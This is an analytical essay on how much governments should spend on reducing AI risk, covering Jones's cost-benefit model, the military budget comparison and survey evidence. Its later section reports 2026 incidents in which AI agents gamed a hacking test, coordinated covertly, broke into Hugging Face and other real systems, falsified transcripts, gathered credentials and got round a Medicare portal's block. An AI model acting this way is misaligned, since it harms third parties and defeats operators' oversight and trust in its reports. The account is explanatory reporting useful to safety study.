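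Uncertain projects can also fail together. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, points out that when projects' results are uncertain and correlated, working down a priority list may not produce the best set. Ten alignment projects that all rely on one idea could all fail if that idea is wrong, so a government that wants to be reasonably sure of some protection should fund different ideas, including a few that look worse on their own.

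*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives Lee some support. It models an AI company that divides its computing power between building more capable models, making them safer and serving customers. Gan asks how much a regulator loses by fixing those shares before anyone knows how safety research works. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, the loss is small unless safety work also makes models more capable. This suggests that ignorance about the technology is a poor reason to wait, but it can't justify any particular public budget, because the model covers only one company's computers and relies on assumed risks.

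### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that every extra dollar helps a little. A reader of *A better statement on AI risk* thought alignment was a single problem, so money would achieve little until someone solved it. On that view, the poor results from $0.1 billion a year are almost no evidence of what $100 billion would do.

Bland and colleagues note that the calculation needs extra conditions for projects that achieve nothing unless fully funded. If solving alignment took $50 billion a year and anything less achieved nothing, the elasticity at $0.1 billion would be zero and the rule would imply spending nothing. The government should instead compare spending the whole $50 billion on alignment with what else that money could do. A compromise of $5 billion would be the worst choice, because it would use up money and achieve nothing. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists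 or where it is.

Even without a step, elasticity can mislead when budgets are tiny. Jones doesn't assume that it is constant. In his model, part of the risk can't be removed at any level of spending, and each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the removable risk that remains. With his baseline values and American GDP at about $32 trillion, the elasticity is roughly 0.00001 when spending is $0.1 billion a year and 0.01 when it is $100 billion. Yet the next dollar removes almost the same amount of risk at both levels. The first elasticity is so small mainly because 1% of a tiny budget is hardly any money, so it isn't evidence that the money is useless.

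Spending could even increase the risk. A commenter on Jones's paper feared that $100 billion a year of government money would leave the world worse off than no spending at all, and observed that many people in the field already accuse each other of making things worse. *AI Safety* (2024), a paper on the limits of safety work, accepts that ordinary measures to limit harm are valuable, except those that encourage faster development of more powerful systems. Gan also considers safety research and capability research hard to tell apart.

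Lee's 50% argument assumes that the worst outcome is wasted money. If the other 50% were the chance that the spending raised the risk by 10%, the expected benefit would be zero. Lee replies that an extra billion would barely speed up AI. This answers the concern that safety money could end up funding capability work, but not the concern that a cheap safety discovery could make a dangerous system good enough to sell.

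People may worry less about foreign invasion because sustained military spending has kept the risk low. Lee observes that these worries have declined over the last century while budgets have stayed much the same, and takes this as a sign of inconsistency. But suppose a country faces a 1% risk of invasion with its present army and a 20% risk with half of it. The army looks too expensive if judged by the 1% risk, even though halving it would make invasion twenty times as likely. The rule can allow for this if the elasticity is high enough. However, an elasticity estimated from small cuts is a reasonable guide only to moving a few billion dollars. Using it to move hundreds of billions would be dangerous because it may miss the point at which deterrence fails.

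American forces also protect other countries, which raises the loss they prevent. *A better statement on AI risk* anticipates this objection, arguing that protecting others can't be the real reason for America's military budget because the country spends only about $100 billion a year on foreign aid. That doesn't follow, because America defends its allies largely with its own ships, aircraft and troops, which the military budget pays for.

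### Budgets without beliefs

One of Lee's readers objected instead that a budget needn't reflect what anyone believes. The reader wrote that, in a democracy, the gap could arise simply because it is 8,000 times easier to agree on a little more military spending than on a little more for AI safety. Military spending preserves the status quo and rewards constituents, while few voters' jobs depend on AI safety. Lee accepted much of this, adding that some companies go out of their way to hire in several states, and admitted that the Letter probably wouldn't persuade politicians with such motives.

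Security money is often allocated this way. When American homeland-security officials divided grants among the states, they first gave every state a guaranteed minimum and then distributed the rest (Quadrifoglio, 2021). The minimums made up 40% of the money. The official theory was that terrorists could strike anywhere, but a critic whom Quadrifoglio quotes found no reasoned analysis behind spreading the money so evenly.

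Bland and colleagues found similar habits in biosecurity. Australia's national agency typically repeats the previous year's allocation, and Florida's environment department used to divide programme funds equally among groups. Florida's equal split doesn't show that officials had studied the dangers and found them equal.

*A better statement on AI risk* blames the spending gap on habit, but it also infers from the gap that governments must be 99.999% sure of avoiding an AI catastrophe. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if habit set the budgets, they aren't evidence of what governments believe about AI. A minister who inherited both budgets can fairly deny being inconsistent, but she then has no reason to think either budget is right.

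## How much spending would cost-benefit analysis support?

A rule for dividing money between the armed forces and AI safety doesn't determine how large either budget should be. One way to estimate that is cost-benefit analysis, which compares the dollar value of the harm a programme prevents with the programme's cost. Jones applied this method to the risk that AI kills everyone and concluded that, under most of the assumptions he tried, America could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP every year on reducing that risk. Stanford GSB puts this at more than $310 billion a year, roughly 150 times what the world is on course to spend on AI safety in 2026. The method is standard, but the calculation seems to contain a units error. Correcting it makes the answer depend much more on how large the risk is and how effectively spending reduces it.

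### The value of a statistical life

Most of the benefit in a cost-benefit analysis of this kind comes from saving lives, so the analyst has to put a monetary value on a life. The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people drive on a road, and a new crash barrier would lower each driver's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. The barrier would prevent one expected death, though nobody would know whose. If each driver would pay $100 for that reduction in risk, together they would pay $10 million, about the figure American agencies use when they set safety rules. The figure comes from small changes in risk, so it is not a sum for which anyone would agree to die.

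If a person's life is valued at $10 million, they should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of death. That is more than annual American GDP per person, which Jones puts at around $85,000. Because the payment protects decades of remaining life, it makes sense to spread it out. If the danger lasts ten to twenty years, the payment comes to 5–10% of income a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so the justified budget also depends on how much of the risk spending can remove.

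None of this counts future generations. According to Jones, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large sums without giving any weight to future people. That matters because many arguments for spending on existential risk appeal to the trillions of people who might live one day, which many finance ministers would find odd as a basis for a budget. At $10 million each, the lives of the 340 million Americans alive today are worth $3,400 trillion, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 would be worth $340 billion.

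### The choice in Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and mitigation, his word for spending that lowers the risk from AI. At the end of a period, which he sets at ten years, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes for good. She chooses her mitigation spending, *x*, to make this sum as large as possible:

satisfaction from consumption now + (1 − risk of extinction) × value of the rest of her life

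Each dollar of mitigation makes her a little poorer now and a little more likely to have a future. At the best split, the last dollar does equal good in both uses:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

On the left is the satisfaction she gives up by consuming a dollar less. On the right is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, *δ*, multiplied by the value of her future life, *V*, which she discounts by about 1% a year (*β*). Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing them by *u*′(*c*) × *c* and writing *s* for the share of income that goes to mitigation gives:

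*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life

Jones converts the value of a life, $10 million, into years of consumption by dividing it by $56,000, American consumption per person in 2023. The result is about 180 years. He guesses that the risk is 1% and the elasticity is at least 0.01. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8%, so on this rough calculation the United States should spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

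The elasticity and the remaining risk both change as spending rises, so for his full results he needs a formula for the risk:

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ* × *e*^(−*αx*))

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and *φ* is the largest share of that risk that spending can remove. The last parameter, *α*, controls how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets *α* by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. At baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable part. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the figure Jones gives in slides from August 2025.

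This is a gloomy view of what some $32 trillion can do, but the model still recommends a very large budget.

### The results as published

The table shows the best level of spending for the baseline and for variations that each change one assumption.

| Case | Spending a year, share of GDP | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
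| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger lasts 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can reduce the optimal budget. If spending a year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk, the optimal share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because the early spending has already removed most of that risk.

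Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges in which every value was equally likely. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the removable share of it from 0% to 100%. Spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of that removable risk. A life was worth $5–15 million, and the danger lasted 5–20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%.

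### When the answer is zero

A zero comes up when even the first dollar costs more than the risk it removes is worth. Jones derives an approximate test for this. The best budget is nothing if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

The calculation multiplies effectiveness, the duration of the danger and willingness to pay. Effectiveness is the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, which is 0.5 at baseline. The danger lasts ten years. Willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all the removable risk. By the time the danger arrives, a 40-year-old American has 30 years left rather than 40, which cuts the value of her life to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. The removable risk is 0.5%, so eliminating it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

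If the other values stay the same, the product drops below 1 when the risk falls below about 0.33%. The exact formula uses −ln(1 − 0.5), or about 0.69, instead of the effectiveness of 0.5, which lowers the threshold to about 0.24%. Both thresholds are calculated here from the baseline values. Jones gives only the example of a 0.1% risk, at which he would spend nothing.

The recommended budget falls quickly as the risk nears the threshold. It is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5%, and the same calculation gives about 2.7% at 0.3%. Two people who disagree about whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.5% would recommend very different budgets, although neither could use data to show the other was wrong.

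### A problem with the units

The baseline budget of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. Removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, and the budget removes only two-thirds of that risk, so it costs more than it is worth.

The formula seems to count the benefits of ten years of spending but only one year of the consumption that the typical person gives up to fund it. A direct calculation supports this. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person and lower each person's chance of dying by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $18,750 at $7.5 million a life. The first dollars do the most good, but each would prevent only about 42 cents of expected loss. With the costs counted for all ten years, the recommended spending is zero in the baseline and in every other case in the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% of GDP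 to about 5%.

This correction is arithmetic based on the March 2025 working paper, and other economists should check it. The economists Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, and Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (slides from July 2025 that carry the wrong year), commented on the paper but did not mention the problem. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified.

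The correction raises the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from 0.24% to about 2.4%. Many people in the field think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though Lashkari quotes critics who think the questions were slanted towards pessimistic answers. At a risk of 5%, with everything else at baseline, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year, much more than America spends on its armed forces. By a rough calculation, only about one in six of the random runs would still support any spending if the risk can be at most 2%, rising to around half if it can be as high as 10%.

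The rough estimate of 1.8% also shrinks. Lashkari rewrites the rule behind it as the elasticity times $100,000 a person, which gives $1,000 a person with an elasticity of 0.01, a value he marks with two question marks. If the $1,000 has to last ten years, it is $100 a person each year, or $34 billion nationally. This is about 0.1% of GDP and still about seventeen times what the world now spends on AI safety. But the result assumes an elasticity of 0.01 at that level of spending, and under the baseline risk formula it would be only about 0.004. That is why the rough rule can support $34 billion a year while the full model supports no spending.

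### How much risk does a dollar remove?

The figures for effectiveness are rough guesses. In slides from July 2025, Jones used an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, while the paper uses 0.01 and 1%. These tenfold differences cancel out, so the result was still 1.8%. He ended the talk by asking what evidence there is on whether mitigation spending works.

It may be more useful to ask what a given budget would have to achieve. In August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". A ten-year programme at that rate would cost $1 trillion. If American lives are valued as in his baseline, it would break even by lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.96%. Under his baseline formula, $1 trillion would lower the risk by only 0.01 points, about a quarter of the reduction needed.

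This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The formula treats the first trillion dollars as only slightly more useful than the tenth, but a field that now spends about $2 billion a year may have much better opportunities at the start. If the first trillion were four times as effective as the formula assumes, $100 billion a year would be worth spending even at a 1% risk. Someone who thinks alignment research has achieved little so far could just as reasonably believe that the formula is too generous. The $10 million value placed on a life matters less to this disagreement than the assumed effectiveness of spending, because plausible values for a life differ by a factor of two or three, while plausible values for effectiveness differ by far more.

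The random runs don't resolve the question either, because their average depends on the ranges Jones chose. When he let the risk go up to 10% instead of 2%, the average recommendation rose from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%. Making every value between 0% and 2% equally likely also puts half the runs above 1%. If a sceptic thinks the risk is between 0.001% and 1%, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely, about four-fifths of her probability lies below 0.24%, where optimal spending at baseline is zero even in the uncorrected model.

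Lashkari questions whether a single calculation of this kind is appropriate. A government that distrusts its probabilities might prefer to plan for the worst plausible one. It will also learn more about the danger as AI improves, so it doesn't have to fix a ten-year budget now. He doesn't work out whether these changes would raise or lower the spending that the calculation supports. The prospect of learning more is a reason to delay the most expensive measures, but also to fund research that would reveal the danger sooner.

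### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones opens his paper by comparing the risk from AI to the pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so he suggests that a similar effort might be worthwhile. He concedes that the analogy has many limits and that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he used an early mortality estimate of 0.44% and found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

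The comparison is less close than it looks. The 0.3% is near the share of Americans who died despite the spending (1.3 million people, or nearly 0.4%). The benefit of the 4% was the deaths it prevented, and a fair comparison would need an estimate of those. Much of the 4% was also never budgeted, because it came from people who stayed at home to protect themselves. Chevalier stresses this difference. Someone who stays at home lowers her own risk most of all, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. But if a country pays to prevent extinction, every other country benefits as much as it does.

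For this reason Chevalier prefers to compare AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone and which no country can deflect for its own benefit alone. NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022 to show that it could be done. She puts the total cost of American asteroid defence at a generous $3 billion, and guesses that it halved the annual risk to the American population from about 2.4 in a million. Over ten years this lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that means about 4,100 expected deaths prevented, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million used in the AI calculation. If that is what the US government will really pay to save a life from extinction, even the uncorrected model would support no spending at baseline.

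Chevalier acknowledges that her $0.75 million figure assumes Washington could have bought more protection at the same price. If further protection cost more, the true figure for what Washington will pay would be higher. Low spending on asteroid defence may also be a mistake. She cites a 2023 poll in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, so the public doesn't seem to be against it. She thinks society should invest significantly in protection against the risk from AI, but she doubts that governments will do so, because voters can't easily judge whether their leaders are spending enough against a danger whose probability is a matter of opinion.

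Other countries may also leave America to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse with AI, since a country that ignores safety can profit from faster development in the meantime. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a calculation that counts only their lives leaves out nearly all the people a successful programme would save. That is a much better argument for sharing the cost than for expecting Congress to pay it alone.

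Chevalier and Lashkari both ask whether extinction is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. If people also care about their grandchildren or the survival of their culture, extinction is worse than that sum, and the value of a statistical life understates the loss.

### If mitigation means slowing down

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a benevolent planner acting for all humanity would do about AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people, which is a broader question than how much to spend. They expect such AI to take over most important decisions. The result is enormous wealth if its goals match humanity's, but people may die out, either at once or later, if they don't. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to avoid extinction even when its probability is low, and might prefer not to build such AI if the risk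 can't be brought down to zero.

The main exception to Growiec and Prettner's result is when people's satisfaction keeps rising with wealth without limit, because the gains from AI can then outweigh the chance of losing everything. Even in that case, they find that the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety. They consider their estimate of the total danger too low because their model leaves out misuse. The planner's willingness to pay measures the value of safety, but it doesn't measure how much safety the spending would buy.

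Not building the AI would mean giving up its benefits. In an earlier paper, summarised in his slides, Jones asked how large a one-off chance of extinction people should accept in return for 10% annual economic growth. Under one common assumption about how people value wealth, the answer was 33%. It fell to 2% or below if people care less than this assumes about extra wealth once they are well off. But it rose back to 25% if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, because more people would then die if AI were delayed.

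In *I think we will be ok*, a report on the conference where economists debated the 2025 paper, Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. He doesn't expect that to happen, because AI is worth too much. Lashkari makes the related point that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. If they are right, much of the cost of mitigation would be lost growth, which a transfer from the military budget wouldn't cover.

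Some of the newest economic models treat safety as a choice that AI companies make, and Gan reviews several from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study a race in which firms choose once between speed and safety, and Fudenberg and Koh study how fast such a race should go. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster technological progress can lower the total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous.

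In Gan's own model, a regulator makes an AI company move computing power from its customers to safety research, and the customers lose about two months' worth of services. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. This removes about a third or more of the risk for a tiny fraction of GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of the country's entire output removes only a quarter of the risk. Both sets of figures are assumptions, but they show how far two economists can differ on what safety work achieves.

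The cost also depends on where the computing power comes from. Gan calculates from one leading company's 2026 accounts that taking it from research on more capable models would cost customers less than taking it from the services they use. A regulator could order either change without any military spending.

### A justified total doesn't say who should pay

Even if better evidence supported spending $100 billion a year, that would be an argument for new money rather than for redirecting military budgets, because Jones's model includes only consumption and mitigation, not armed forces.

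Anyone arguing for reallocation would also have to count the lives that military spending saves. If $100 billion a year of that spending lowered the chance of a war that would kill 100 million Americans by 0.2 percentage points over a decade, it would prevent 200,000 expected deaths. An AI programme of the same size that cut the risk of extinction by 0.05 points would prevent 170,000 expected American deaths. It would pass the cost-benefit test, but taking the money from the armed forces would still be a mistake. If the programme cut the risk by 0.1 points instead, it would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, and the transfer would save lives.

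The size of the total does not show where the money should come from either. An average recommendation of 8.1% of GDP is about two and a half times what America spends on its armed forces by NATO's count, so even the entire military budget would not cover it. The more modest $34 billion is about 3% of the national defence budget. Congress could find that much in many places, though it is unclear whether anyone could spend it well at short notice.

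A programme can also pass the test and still be poor value compared with others. In the comments on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, one reader pointed out that the best health charities in poor countries save a life for around $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the $10 million used in the AI calculation. Governments value their own citizens' safety at far more than $5,000 a life, so the comparison is unlikely to persuade a treasury. But it applies as much to the last fighter aircraft bought as to AI safety. Jones doesn't propose cutting spending on aircraft or aid. The only funding source he raises is a tax on the chips that AI companies use, which he leaves as a question for further study.

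## How strong is the evidence that advanced AI is a security threat?

In Jones's model, a government should spend anything from nothing to several percent of GDP on reducing AI risk, depending largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Until recently, the evidence on that likelihood was little more than laboratory tests and expert opinion. Then, between July and September 2026, companies and the Australian government disclosed that AI agents had broken into real computer systems without anyone intending them to. These break-ins are good evidence that AI systems can hack skilfully and act against their operators' intentions, but much weaker evidence that AI could kill large numbers of people.

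### Loss of control

The largest incident began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave AI agents software to attack on computers that should have had no open route to the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

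METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave one another messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One coordinating agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

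According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. They then gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or services.

The agents did all this to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check methods, so the agents could have stopped days earlier with the same result. OpenAI suspects that its training was partly to blame, since an earlier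 training run had rewarded similar cheating.

The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, which is one part of loss of control. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". The other part is that nobody could have stopped them, which is less clear because for a long time nobody tried. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After a security alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did not begin shutting down the tests until 19 July, the day it spotted suspicious activity and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

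Future agents may be harder to catch. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, and operators can't stop misconduct that a falsified transcript hides. OpenAI also found that some agents set aside their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. Researchers who fear loss of control have long predicted something like this, because access and resources are useful for almost any goal, but these agents were only pursuing a test score. METR's findings are provisional because it relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the transcripts, and it says these tools are often unreliable.

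OpenAI's disclosure led its rival Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published malicious software, which 15 real computers downloaded and ran in the hour or so before the host removed it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

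A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left these models connected to the internet, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, and they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. They needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That description is generous to the oldest model, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real but never stopped for that reason. The newest model did stop once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat reassuring, but warns against reading much into three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison.

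Both companies had asked their models to hack something, but nobody had asked the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website on 18 June to do so. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines. When the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, refused it some information, it got round the block. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The government's systems missed the breach, and OpenAI didn't report it until 10 September, twelve weeks later (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on both failures).

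This small breach may be the most informative of the three disclosures, because it suggests that a model will sometimes hack its way past an obstacle during ordinary work. OpenAI's technical report has another example, from a training run in May. An agent completing a spreadsheet couldn't open some of the files it needed, so it tried, unsuccessfully, to break into another system to reach the internet.

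### Misuse and rival states

The Hugging Face incident is arguably better evidence about misuse than about loss of control. Agents that nobody had told to target the company found previously unknown flaws in its software and used them to move through its systems for three days. A criminal gang or an intelligence service could deliberately direct such agents at a target. OpenAI and Anthropic both believe that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked what their models did in testing, but those safeguards wouldn't stop someone who steals a model or downloads one without them. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon. It has some reason to present its own failure as a problem for everyone, but models have improved so quickly that its forecast is hard to dismiss.

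Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute support the view that advanced AI is a security threat. The institute built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But no staff were defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that a leading model can take over a weakly defended network, but not that it could get past the security team at a large bank.

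A state also appears to have used AI in this way. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Claude also made up some findings, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic named no victims and published few technical details, so outsiders largely have to rely on its account.

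If Anthropic is right, a rival state's spies already find commercial AI useful. But states were breaking into one another's networks long before they had AI, and a campaign with a handful of successes looks like easier espionage rather than a new kind of threat. There is almost no public evidence for the more serious fear, that a country with better AI could defeat another's armed forces outright. This absence is only mildly reassuring, because armed forces keep their best results secret.

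Biological weapons could kill far more people than a hacked network, but the best experiment found little evidence that AI helps novices with the laboratory work. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with access to AI models and the rest with only the internet. The trial's main measure was whether participants completed the core series of tasks. About 5% of the AI group did, compared with nearly 7% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

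Those percentages represent four successes against five, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate put its success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6, or from a slight hindrance to a substantial help. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. The trial gives good reason to doubt that the chatbots of 2025 could enable a beginner to make biological weapons. It doesn't establish what newer models could do, or how much they could help someone who already has laboratory training.

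### What researchers and forecasters expect

All of these incidents and experiments fall far short of a catastrophe, so estimates of how likely one is come from asking people. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

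AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published papers at leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Only about 10% replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. The answers are two years old and predate all the incidents above.

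The question sets no deadline and counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the researchers' 10% covers more than the chance that AI kills everyone. Their answers also depend heavily on wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, and the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording matters that much when researchers predict progress in their own field, the 10% estimate could easily have come out at 5% or 20%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 round, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

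In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, spent months exchanging arguments about risks to humanity. The two groups still disagreed widely. The table shows their median estimates.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.1% |

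The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction estimates matters for budgets. In the corrected version of Jones's model, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, which lies between the two estimates. But the danger in that model lasts only ten years, while the forecasts run to 2100. Spread evenly over that time, the experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% a decade, which is enough to justify some spending in the uncorrected model, where the threshold is 0.24%, but not in the corrected one. The superforecasters' figure comes to about 0.05% a decade, which is below both thresholds. Someone who accepts the experts' figure could still support a large budget by arguing that most of the danger falls in the next ten years.

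Superforecasters and experts seem to disagree more about what capable AI would do than about when it will arrive. In the Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The comparison with the tournament is loose because the survey came four years later.

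*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 about disasters that could happen sooner. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. These estimates look much worse than the Institute's forecasts, but they use a much lower bar for catastrophe: more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The results are more useful for comparing risks. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Even allowing for cost-effective countermeasures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks above 10%.

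Some AI researchers give much higher numbers in public, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People with alarming estimates have more reason to publicise them, so these figures are a poor guide to what the field thinks.

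More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This shows that concern is widespread, but it doesn't help in choosing between 1% and 10%. Language models' estimates don't help either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question, but warns that the models were probably repeating what they had learned in training, including published polls of experts.

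### No past cases to count

None of the 2026 incidents caused mass casualties, and hackers have done more damage without autonomous agents. In 2022, for example, a breach at the Australian health insurer Medibank exposed the personal data of about 9.7 million current and former customers, while the Medicare agent seems to have reached no patient records.

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, as insurers do by counting fires and astronomers do by counting asteroid craters and tracking orbits. The fact that none has happened yet is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 50% in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the world would still have had a 1 in 16 chance of avoiding one. Today's systems are also so much more capable than those of 2022 that the early years are hardly evidence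 about the next few.

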